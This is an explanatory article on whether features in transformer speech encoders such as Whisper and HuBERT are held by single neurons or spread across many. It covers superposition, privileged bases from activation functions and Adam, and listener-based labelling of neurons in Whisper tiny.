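# Are features in transformer speech encoders held by single neurons or spread across many?

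## What is a speech encoder, and what would make one of its neurons interpretable?

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each short time frame. Other components then use those vectors, such as a decoder that writes a transcript or a classifier that identifies the speaker. Encoders have also become a common way to feed sound into large language models, as *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) notes for Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. The encoders discussed here are transformers, neural networks made up mostly of a stack of near-identical blocks.

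To find out what such a vector contains, researchers have to choose whether to examine single numbers in the list, groups of numbers, or weighted combinations of most of them. They disagree about which of these suits speech encoders. Part of the disagreement is about the models themselves, and part arises because researchers measure in different places and mean different things by "interpretable".

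### From sound to vectors

Whisper receives one second of speech as 16,000 samples. It first converts them to a log-Mel spectrogram by ordinary signal processing, which *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. A 25-millisecond window moves along the recording in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step the software records the energy in 80 frequency bands. This turns the second of speech into about 100 frames of 80 numbers each. Two small convolution layers then mix each frame with its neighbours, and the second layer moves two frames at a time, which halves the count to 50. The model adds a code for position in time and passes the 50 vectors through its transformer blocks, which output 50 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, so the encoder's full output is 1,500 vectors.

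Inside the blocks, attention lets every frame draw on every other frame, so a vector could describe sound from elsewhere in the clip. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), a study of the smallest Whisper model, Ellena Reid tested this by replacing the first 50 output vectors with the ones the encoder produces for padding. The transcript lost only its first two words. The test used a single clip, but it gives some support to the usual method in studies of phones in speech encoders, which pairs the activations at one frame with the sound at the same frame.

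Two other encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, apply seven convolution layers directly to the waveform instead of using a spectrogram. The layers advance by 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 steps, which multiply to 320 samples between output vectors, or 20 milliseconds again. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the output rate as 49 vectors a second, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound.

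The models differ more in how they were trained. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned by self-supervision, which needs only audio. The training procedure for wav2vec 2.0 hides about half of the time steps, and the model has to pick the correct vector for each hidden step from a set that also contains 100 incorrect ones. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simpler task, in which a clustering algorithm sorts short frames of audio into 100 clusters and the model predicts the cluster of each hidden frame. A second round repeats this with 500 clusters made from the first model's internal vectors. The smallest HuBERT trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the larger ones trained on 60,000.

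MelHuBERT is a variant of HuBERT that needs less computation. Lin, Lee and Tang (2022) noticed that the seven convolution layers took up a third of HuBERT's computation, so in *MelHuBERT* they replaced those layers with a 40-band log-Mel spectrogram, joining every two 10-millisecond frames into one. They kept the 12 transformer blocks, and pre-training time fell by 31.2%. The model is relevant here because Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) used it for most of their work in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*.

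None of these models was trained to predict phones, the individual speech sounds labelled in a recording, such as [m] or [ah]. If a neuron in one of them tracks [m], that tracking developed while the model was trained on a different target.

| Encoder | Blocks | Width of each vector | Neurons per block | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 4 | 384 | 1,536 | 39M, with decoder |
| Whisper small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 244M, with decoder |
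| Whisper large | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 1,550M, with decoder |
| wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, BASE | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 95M |
| wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, LARGE | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 317M |
| HuBERT X-LARGE | 48 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 964M |

### Inside a block

The vector for each frame runs through the whole stack as a kind of running total. Every block reads from it and adds something back, and researchers call it the residual stream. Each block makes two additions. Attention contributes information from other frames. The feed-forward part then works on each frame separately, and this is where the neurons are. Leaving out the constant terms, its formula is

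FFN(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

In HuBERT BASE, x is a vector of 768 numbers. The matrix W₁ maps it to 3,072 numbers, the activation function f transforms each one separately, and W₂ maps the result back to 768 numbers, which are added to the stream. The 3,072-number vector that f outputs is the feed-forward hidden layer (many papers call it the MLP layer), and a neuron is one of its coordinates.

Neuron i has its own column of W₁, kᵢ, and its own row of W₂, vᵢ. Its activation is f(x·kᵢ). For the usual choices of f, this is large when x, the vector for the current sound, strongly matches the pattern kᵢ. The block then multiplies vᵢ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Lin and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and colleagues, call the k's keys and the v's values.

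Most research records activations in one of two places. Most neuron studies measure the hidden layer after f, while most studies with learned dictionaries measure the residual stream. Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* lists other options, including the attention layer's outputs, queries, keys and values. A finding in the hidden layer does not carry over to the residual stream, or the reverse. Suppose a single neuron in the hidden layer held [m] and nothing else. It would add vᵢ to the stream, and vᵢ normally has nonzero entries in most of the 768 positions. The same feature would then be held by one unit in the hidden layer and spread over hundreds in the residual stream.

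*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for any output coordinate of a linear layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses it only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for example by applying an activation function to each one. The narrower definition is better here, and under it the numbers in the residual stream are coordinates but don't count as neurons.

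### Three ways to store a feature

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a phone, a speaker's gender, or laughter. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not quite happy with any. The first includes any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second includes only properties that humans can understand, which rules out any that a network may have discovered but people have no word for. The third, which they tentatively adopted, includes properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. In practice, studies of speech mostly use the second definition, since they start from properties that somebody has already labelled.

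A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates whose value tracks a feature. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Most work in this area assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that activation vectors are, at least roughly, sums of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The hypothesis does not specify how these directions line up with individual neurons.

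Each feature might have its own neuron, with one for [m], another for [s] and another for laughter. Each neuron would then be monosemantic, responding to only one feature. The equivalent in neuroscience is the "grandmother cell", a term that began as a joke, according to Ivanitskiy and colleagues.

Or there might be no more features than dimensions, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, but with those directions rotated relative to the neurons. Most neurons would then look polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, but someone who found the right rotation could separate every feature cleanly.

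The remaining possibility is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular and some must overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this by having small networks compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

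Phones alone would not push an encoder into superposition, because Lin and colleagues work with only 39 of them and the stream in HuBERT BASE has 768 coordinates. The argument for superposition has to rest on everything else in a recording, such as phones in particular contexts, words, accents, individual voices, coughs and traffic.

### Two examples with two neurons

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with only two neurons. Let m be the strength of [m] in a frame and l the strength of laughter, and store them along directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Then

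neuron 1 = 0.707(m + l)

neuron 2 = 0.707(m − l)

Both neurons respond to both features, but the two feature directions are perpendicular, so 0.707 × (neuron 1 + neuron 2) recovers m exactly, whatever the value of l. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this 45-degree case to separate two ideas that often appear together: mixed neurons and overlapping feature directions. Rotating the axes can change whether a neuron looks mixed, but it can't change whether two feature directions overlap, because the angle between them stays the same.

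We can add a third feature, [s], by spreading the three directions evenly around the circle: [m] at (1, 0), [s] at (−1/2, 0.866) and laughter at (−1/2, −0.866). Any two of them overlap, with an inner product of −1/2. We read a feature by multiplying the two neuron values by the matching entries of its direction, adding the products, and setting negative results to zero.

| Present in the frame | Neuron 1, neuron 2 | Raw readout for [m], [s], laughter | Negatives set to zero |
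|---|---|---|---|
| [m] | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| [s] | −0.5, 0.866 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| [m] and laughter | 0.5, −0.866 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| all three equally | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the two numbers give a perfect readout of all three. When two are present, the readout gives the right pair at half strength. When all three are present, the vector is identical to the one for silence, so no method could tell them apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions for red, green and blue instead of sounds, and show that the two numbers determine the colour uniquely as long as at most two of the three are present. The scheme therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning absent most of the time. It suits phones, since a frame normally carries one phone label out of several dozen, but it suits a speaker's gender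 badly, because gender is present in every frame of speech.

Shi and colleagues use a definition from Prieto and colleagues' *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that has two conditions. Feature directions must interfere, and some decoder must still be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy if they are sparse enough. The three-feature code meets both conditions, but the 45-degree code fails the first because its feature directions do not interfere.

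So a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. It shows that features do not line up with neurons, which would also happen if the features were simply rotated relative to the neurons. Papers sometimes blur this distinction, as when Aparin and colleagues explain "polysemantic" as meaning that a model learns more features than a layer has dimensions. The reverse inference does hold, because if a model represents more features than a layer has neurons, those features cannot each have their own neuron.

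Neurons that seem clean can also mislead a listener who plays only the top-activating examples, the clips on which a neuron responds most strongly. In the three-feature code, neuron 1 peaks on [m] and neuron 2 peaks on [s], so both sound monosemantic, and laughter never turns up. In the 45-degree code, where the features don't overlap, neuron 1 peaks on clips with [m] and laughter together, so it sounds mixed. The listener would get both cases backwards. Such a neat reversal is unlikely in practice, because real layers have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and common activation functions cut off most of the negative range, but the risk is still a reason to also play clips that activate a neuron less strongly.

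### What "interpretable" can mean

In the everyday sense, a neuron is interpretable if a person can listen to clips and name what it responds to. Reid did this for Whisper tiny with 10,000 two-second clips, naming one neuron "m" and another "j/ch/sh". This approach needs no labelled data and can reveal features nobody thought to look for, but the results depend on the listener's judgment and on which clips are in the collection.

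By another standard, a neuron is interpretable if its response predicts a label. Lin and colleagues took recordings with a phone label on every frame and counted how often each neuron ranked among the most active 1% during [ah]. This test needs no listeners and covers every neuron at once, but it can find only properties that are in the labels. A neuron may also encode a property even when the prediction fails, because the result depends on how its response is read. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features stored in one number, which one feature raises and the other lowers. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly.

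The most demanding sense is causal, meaning that changing the neuron changes the output in the way its name implies. Researchers call such interventions steering. Sadov turned down a "th" unit in Whisper tiny, and "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. That unit was an entry in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding directions, rather than a neuron. Lin and colleagues zeroed the value vectors of a group of neurons associated with female voices, and the model's errors in identifying speakers rose much more for women than for men.

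A neuron can meet one of these standards and fail another. Shi and colleagues point out that a network need not use a feature just because someone can describe it well. A neuron might track [m] reliably even though later layers don't use its output. The causal test is also harder to run on some encoders, because it requires an output that shows the effect of a change. Whisper has a decoder, so the effect can be seen directly in its transcript. HuBERT and its relatives output only vectors, so Lin and colleagues had to fine-tune MelHuBERT to identify speakers before they could run their test on voices, and fine-tuning can itself change what the neurons respond to.

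## Why should an activation function make single neurons meaningful?

The numbers in an activation vector are coordinates along a set of axes, and coordinates along a different set of axes could hold the same information. Studying single coordinates makes sense only if something in the network treats their axes differently from all other directions. Such axes form a privileged basis. The activation function is the most obvious source of a privileged basis in a transformer, which is why most studies of single neurons measure the feed-forward hidden layer and not the residual stream.

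### Rotating the residual stream

Suppose someone takes a trained encoder and rotates its residual stream, multiplying the vector x for every frame by the same rotation matrix R. On its own, this would wreck the model. But every block reads the stream through one set of matrices and writes to it through another, so the person can edit those matrices to compensate. In the feed-forward part, RᵀW₁ takes the place of W₁, and W₂R takes the place of W₂. Since R multiplied by its transpose Rᵀ gives the identity matrix,

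f(xR · RᵀW₁) · W₂R = f(xW₁)W₂ · R

The neurons receive the same inputs as before, and the block adds the same vector, rotated like everything else in the stream. Similar edits work for attention, for the layers that feed the first block and for whatever uses the final output. Apart from a complication with layer normalisation, discussed below, the edited model gives the same output as the original for every recording, but the stream's coordinates are now different mixtures of the old ones.

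Elhage and colleagues make this argument about word embeddings, where any invertible matrix can replace the rotation. If coordinate 200 of the residual stream tracked [m], an equally good rotated copy of the model would have no such coordinate, and nothing in the architecture would make training favor either one. Sadov left the residual stream out of his search for meaningful single coordinates in Whisper for this reason. The rotation changes the direction for [m], but a method that searches for directions can find it in either copy.

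### Why neurons can't be rotated

The same edit fails in the hidden layer. Changing W₁ to W₁R would rotate the inputs to the neurons, but W₂ could undo the rotation only if rotating before applying f gave the same result as rotating after. ReLU, the activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, does not have this property.

Rotating the inputs (1, −1) of two neurons by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation moves to (0.71, 0.71). No choice of W₂ can correct for the difference on all inputs, because ReLU discards different information in the two cases.

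| Function | Apply, then turn | Turn, then apply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no activation function) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| ReLU | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0) |
| GELU | (0.71, 0.48) | (1.30, 0) |
| Gate: two copies of the input multiplied together | (0, 1.41) | (2, 0) |

GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. A gated unit computes two linear maps of x and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, usually after passing one of them through an activation function. The table omits that function to show that coordinate-wise multiplication alone singles out the axes. Gated units are common in recent language models, but Whisper uses plain GELU in its feed-forward layers (as shown in the code Sadov reprints), and so do the released versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

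Renumbering the neurons in the hidden layer still leaves the network's output unchanged, as does doubling a neuron's input and halving its outgoing weights in a ReLU layer. Neither change mixes one neuron with another, so each hidden layer in HuBERT BASE has 3,072 identifiable axes. The 768 coordinates of its residual stream, however, are arbitrary under the rotation argument.

### The dip in GELU

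The formula for GELU is

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x.

| x | Φ(x) | GELU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| −0.75 | 0.227 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 1.95 |

For large positive inputs, GELU barely differs from ReLU. As the input falls below zero, GELU's output drops to a minimum of about −0.17, near x = −0.75, and then rises back towards zero, so two different inputs can produce the same negative output. An activation of −0.15 can come from an input of about −0.47 or about −1.09, and −0.004 can come from −3 or −0.008.

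This makes it hard to define when a neuron is inactive. With ReLU, zero means that the sound did not match the neuron's pattern. With GELU, frames that strongly oppose the pattern and frames unrelated to it both end up near zero, while a frame that mildly opposes the pattern gets the lowest activation. For a mild mismatch, the block adds −0.17 times the neuron's value vector to the stream, whereas for a strong mismatch it adds almost nothing. Sorting clips by activation therefore does not put the neuron's "opposite" at the bottom of the list. Recording GELU's inputs instead of its outputs would avoid the problem, because the inputs stay in order from strongest mismatch to strongest match.

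The dip is shallow compared with positive activations, which have no upper limit, but it shows up in practice. Sadov found [m] at both the highest and the lowest activations of one neuron in Whisper tiny.

### Why features might line up with neurons

This shows only that the neurons' axes are identifiable, not why a network would put features on them. The earlier example that stored [m] and laughter at 45 degrees to two neurons gives one reason. If ReLU acts on those neurons, a frame with laughter alone goes from (0.707, −0.707) to (0.707, 0), and the readout that used to separate the two features now gives half a unit of each. If each feature had its own neuron, ReLU would leave both values unchanged, since neither is ever negative. A network that needs to keep the two sounds apart therefore benefits from aligning each with its own neuron.

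The network can also avoid this problem by adding 1 to the input of neuron 2, which keeps that input positive for any m and l between 0 and 1. ReLU then changes nothing, and the next layer can subtract the 1, so the rotated code works as well as the aligned one. The axes matter only to the extent that the network uses the bend in the activation function.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this condition into a theorem. The paper counts a ReLU neuron as used if some of the task's inputs switch it on, others leave it off, and the next layer gives its output some weight. It proves that if two networks' activations match up to a linear map and a constant shift at two successive layers, every used neuron in the first network must correspond to a single neuron in the second, apart from numbering and scale. This is because a used neuron leaves a crease in the next layer's output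 at the inputs where the neuron switches on, and a linear map that loses no information cannot remove a crease.

The theorem also gives a minimum of m/d for the share of neurons that match, where d is the layer's width and m is the fewest used neurons the task requires. If a task needed 1,536 used neurons in a layer of 3,072, at least half would have to match. Harder tasks raise m, so Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hard tasks cause privileged axes.

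It is unclear how much of this applies to speech encoders. The main results cover networks that use ReLU or a smooth function, softplus, and have no residual stream. Real networks also never match exactly, though Yamins and Nayebi extend the result to approximate matches. Two networks could also share a neuron that responds to both [m] and coughing. This neuron would match under the theorem, but a listener would still call it polysemantic.

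Elhage and colleagues write that a privileged basis encourages features to correspond to neurons, but superposition works against this. Their small ReLU networks had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also found that such toy networks can compute absolute values while their features are in superposition. With separate neurons, each absolute value would take two, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Superposition lets a network compute more absolute values by sharing neurons. An activation function therefore doesn't rule out overlapping features, even in the layer where it acts. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about what carries over to real networks, and the toy results don't establish how far features in a speech encoder are held by single neurons or spread across many.

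### Experiments that change the activation function

If an activation function makes activations align with its axes, moving those axes should move the activations too. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. The networks applied tanh, an S-shaped activation function, along chosen directions, most of which differed from the neurons' axes. For each direction, the function takes the vector's component along it, applies tanh to that number and puts the result back along the same direction. One network had 24 neurons and 48 directions.

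Bird excluded other influences as far as possible by using ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam and omitting normalisation. Bird also put no activation function before the layer under study, since one there could have squashed the activations into position directly.

To measure alignment, Bird swept a cone, the "spotlight", through the plane between each pair of chosen directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. The cone reached about 26 degrees from its centre. Before training, the share was very low throughout. After training, it rose near the chosen directions and fell between them, because the activations had gathered around the activation function's axes. In a network with 10 neurons and 20 directions, sweeps along the standard neuron axes or random axes gave no comparable pattern.

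The alignment was uneven, since some planes peaked at around 90% of the dataset and many stayed near zero. Clustering alone also doesn't make an axis meaningful. In a larger network trained to rebuild small photographs, Bird hand-picked a few axes that seemed to track vehicles, eyes, or woodland versus sea and sky, but described these interpretations as subjective. Other axes showed no such variation between categories.

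A follow-up, Bird's *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no special axes because it applies tanh to the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction alone. This version can be applied before or after any rotation with the same result. For example, the vector (1, −1) becomes (0.89, 0) after a 45-degree turn in either order. The two functions agree along the neuron axes, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they treat vectors off those axes. Activations tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh and stayed continuous with the other version. The clusters were also associated with somewhat higher reconstruction error, which Bird treats as preliminary evidence that forcing features onto axes can worsen a network's performance.

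Anthropic tried a different function in language models, with the aim of making neurons easier to interpret. According to a forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, its researchers had made little progress on feed-forward layers until then. The new function was

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns the inputs of all the neurons in the layer into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest. Two neurons with inputs (3, 1) get outputs of about (2.64, 0.12), so the stronger one nearly silences the weaker. With inputs (2, 2), both drop to 1. A feature that relies on many moderately active neurons therefore loses much of its strength, while a feature with one strongly active neuron keeps most of it.

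Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with this one and had people judge neurons in randomised, blinded tests. The share of neurons that seemed on quick inspection to have a describable meaning rose substantially, with little or no loss in the models' performance. But the paper also reports some evidence for superposition, so a larger share of readable neurons does not mean that the remaining features disappeared.

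Bird's networks processed images and Anthropic's processed text, so these experiments don't establish how speech encoders respond to a change of activation function. The rotation argument does apply to speech encoders, because it depends only on the form of the activation function. Researchers still have to measure speech encoders directly to find out how strongly their features line up with neurons.

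### Normalisation and attention

In practice, coordinates of the residual stream are slightly more special than random directions, though according to the rotation argument they should not be. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) considered three possible causes in transformers: layer normalisation, the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and Adam, the usual training algorithm. They confidently ruled out the first two and tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause.

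Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Subtracting the mean affects only one direction, the one with equal weight on every coordinate, and the division treats all remaining directions alike. The gains are more likely to make single coordinates special, because every coordinate has its own.

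In Whisper, though, the normalisation gains are harmless. Whisper normalises a copy of the stream before attention or the feed-forward part, so the next operation is always multiplication by a matrix. Multiplying each row of W₁ by the matching gain and setting the gains to 1 leaves the output unchanged. The larger HuBERT models use the same order.

HuBERT BASE normalises the residual stream itself, after each addition. The rescaled vector goes both into the next matrix and directly to the next addition. The direct route has no matrix to absorb the gains, so unequal gains scale some coordinates of the stream more than others. Layer normalisation can therefore privilege individual coordinates more in HuBERT BASE than in Whisper, though this argument does not establish how large the effect is.

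Attention also contains a softmax, and Sadov lists the activations of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, alongside the hidden layer as places with a preferred basis. That seems too broad for the coordinates inside a head. The softmax is applied to scores, one per frame, so the axes it singles out are positions in time, not features of the sound. Each score is an inner product between a query and a key, and rotating both together leaves it unchanged. The values pass through only linear steps. A rotation that mixed two heads would change the result, so attention does set groups of coordinates apart, but it does not single out any coordinate within a group.

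### Adam

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Rotating the weights would rotate the gradient with them, so training would take the same path in rotated form. Adam instead divides the change to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On its first step, every weight therefore moves by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

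Adam has preferred axes in much the same way as ReLU does, because rotating the gradients before Adam's step gives a different direction from rotating the step afterwards. Suppose two weights have gradients (3, 1). Ignoring the overall sign and the learning rate, Adam's first step is (1, 1), and rotating that step by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41). Rotating the gradients first gives (1.41, 2.83), for which Adam's step is again (1, 1). Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were all trained with Adam or a close variant of it.

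Caples and Neuhaus took up this explanation in 2024, after observing that some coordinates in the residual streams of language models are far larger than theory predicts. In a comment, Caples argued that gradient descent pushes features neither toward nor away from alignment, and that a random starting point is very unlikely to be aligned. He guessed that a model that began training with Adam and then switched optimizers would keep its privileged axes. The weak part of the explanation is still how Adam's separate treatment of coordinates would move features onto them. Caples wrote only that this happens "somehow".

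### How special are the axes of trained networks?

The most direct test is to rotate a trained network's activations and see what is lost. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using residual-stream activations from 12 language models in six families. They recorded two models' activations on 627 sentences, paired each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Then they rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the matching. Rotation preserves all distances between activation vectors, so any drop in correlation has to come from the change of axes.

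The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The original axes did better in every pair of models, but by only 0.021, or about 8%. Rotation also lowered the average correlation when the targets were brain scans of people reading the sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

For labelled properties of language, such as grammatical correctness or how pleasant a word is, the average advantage of the original axes ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. Results were less consistent across models here. The original axes did better in all 12 models on grammar, but in only nine on emotional ratings.

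de Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible rotation, and it beat the original axes by a wide margin on both the model and the language comparisons, for all 12 models. They call the axes "partially canonical". Someone who reads single coordinates of the stream gets slightly more than chance would give, and much less than a suitable choice of directions would. A better-than-random axis can still respond to several unrelated features, because the test asks only whether it carries more information about a target than a random mixture does.

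Most of the advantage came from training. In five sizes of a language model called Pythia, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. It grew most late in training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the stream may get its axes from the neurons. Adam separately adjusts each weight that connects a neuron to a stream coordinate, so a coordinate that ends up taking most of its input from a few neurons will share their tuning. They leave testing this to future work. They also note renewed interest in analyzing language models by their neurons, including to trace circuits.

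Earlier work on vision and hearing found stronger effects. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that axes were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. The networks were convolutional. De Varda and colleagues, who describe the 2026 version of the study as covering both vision and hearing, note that the original axes in those networks came much closer to the best possible rotation than in language models.

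A related experiment suggests that such axes help performance. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers to either match or avoid a reference network's axes, one layer at a time. The matching networks were more accurate for every layer, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. However, the measure of alignment also depends on the overall arrangement of the activations, so some networks may have done worse because they had to avoid a good arrangement as well as good axes.

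De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may need more mixing than vision, since the same vector has to serve grammar, meaning and reasoning at once. But they measured a residual stream that has no activation function, whereas convolutional networks usually apply one to the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The weaker alignment could therefore come from where they measured as much as from language.

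Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used image networks to predict one person's brain scans and checked whether the predictions relied mostly on a small subset of coordinates. In some vision transformers they did, to a surprising degree, even though no activation function acts on the outputs of the layers they used. So the axes are not always close to random when there is no activation function. Among networks with the same architecture, self-supervision and training on paired images and text gave more specialised coordinates than training on category labels. Speech encoders could differ in the same way, since Whisper learned from transcripts and HuBERT from audio alone. A rotation test on both, in the stream and in the hidden layer, would separate the effect of training from the effect of the activation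 function.

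## What do individual neurons in Whisper respond to?

Most of the published evidence on single neurons in Whisper's encoder comes from 50 neurons in Whisper tiny, which one listener, Ellena Reid, labelled for *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026) credit her study as the first large-scale interpretability analysis of Whisper. Their own experiments on the largest Whisper model use other methods and don't label neurons.

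### Fifty neurons labelled by ear

For each neuron, Reid took the clips from her set of 10,000 that activated it most, turned up the volume around the frame where the activation peaked, and wrote down the sound she heard there.

Her table covers neurons 0 to 49 of block 2, the third of the encoder's four blocks, since the numbering starts at 0.

| What Reid heard | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
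| One speech sound or a short sequence | 28 | m, w, st, eer, the |
| Several alternatives, or vowels in general | 9 | j/ch/sh, b/d, e/i |
| Noise, or a microphone turning on | 3 | |
| Nothing she could name | 10 | |

Reid labelled 40 of the first 50 neurons, and 37 of those labels are speech sounds. The layer has 1,536 neurons, so the table covers about 3% of it. The order of neurons in a layer has no meaning, so the first 50 are about as good as a random sample. If Reid had judged the whole layer the same way, she would probably have labelled between two thirds and nine tenths of it.

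The single listener is a bigger problem than the small sample, because nobody else labelled the same neurons to show how often two people would agree. Reid also didn't compare her neurons with randomly chosen directions, whose top clips can sound coherent too. She did warn that relying on clips from a dataset could bias the features towards what it contains.

The labels use ordinary spelling, which causes some confusion. The letters "c" and "q" both usually stand for a [k] sound. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* labels neuron 16 with a capital "I" in its blog version and a lowercase "l" in its forum version. These two letters look identical in many typefaces but stand for very different sounds.

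Three of the 50 neurons also share the label "w", and "th", "p" and "l" each appear at least twice. At that rate the whole layer would contain around 90 neurons labelled "w", though an estimate from three cases is very rough. So even if every label were right, the labels wouldn't show that a single neuron holds [w]. The three neurons could be near-duplicates, or each could respond to [w] in different surroundings. Reid's table can't distinguish these possibilities because a one-letter label is too coarse.

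The features Reid heard also depended on depth. In a forum reply, she said she couldn't find any "listenable" features in blocks 0 and 1, and guessed that neurons there respond to frequency patterns that people don't recognise as sounds. Her three examples from the last block were "said", "way/wait" and "f", and the first two are close to whole words. In the first block of the decoder, she found neurons whose top clips had related meanings, including one whose clips included "cheese", "this salad" and "for lunch".

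### One broad sound or several?

Reid then listened to clips from different ranges of activation, not only the highest. Some neurons that had seemed to respond to one sound also responded to others at lower activations. In block 2, for example, neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". She concluded that acoustic neurons are polysemantic, as neurons in language and image models often are.

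But a polysemantic neuron normally responds to unrelated things, and these sounds are closely related. "ch" starts with the tongue blocking the air, as in [t], and releases into "sh". "j" is "ch" with the vocal cords vibrating. The hard "c" of "cat" and the "g" of "get" use the same tongue position and differ mainly in voicing. A phonetician could describe neuron 3 as responding to one feature, a blockage at the back of the mouth.

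*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) raises the same question about images, using the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs. The unit is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. By that reasoning, neuron 1 is polysemantic at the level of phones and may be monosemantic at the level of phonetic classes. Neither description is wrong, but it is too easy to find a suitable class after hearing the clips. A fairer test would fix the class beforehand and check that the neuron responds to all of its members and little else. That would mean including the "zh" in "measure" when testing neuron 1 and checking that [b] and [d] do not activate neuron 3.

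Another possibility is that neuron 1 is really a "j" neuron. If the encoder gives similar vectors to similar sounds, a neuron that matches "j" will also respond, more weakly, to "ch" and "sh". Konstantine Sadov interpreted the neuron this way when he repeated Reid's test in November 2024. At lower activations he heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr", and thought they all sounded somewhat like "j". He suggested that a high activation could mean near-certainty that the sound is "j", and a lower one less certainty.

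This reading gives the neuron a more coherent meaning, but the neuron still couldn't identify the sound on its own. A middling activation could come from a clear "ch" or an indistinct "j", and later layers would need other neurons to tell which. Neuron 18, which Reid's table labels just "ch", is a candidate. Changing neuron 1's activation and checking how the transcript changes could show whether the decoder treats it as "j" or as something broader, but neither Reid nor Sadov reports doing that for a single neuron.

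### Sadov's replication

Sadov built a viewer that finds the recordings that most strongly activate a chosen neuron and marks the activation peaks on their spectrograms. He used it on the same layer of Whisper tiny, with audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, and found that the top activations for the first 50 neurons followed Reid's table.

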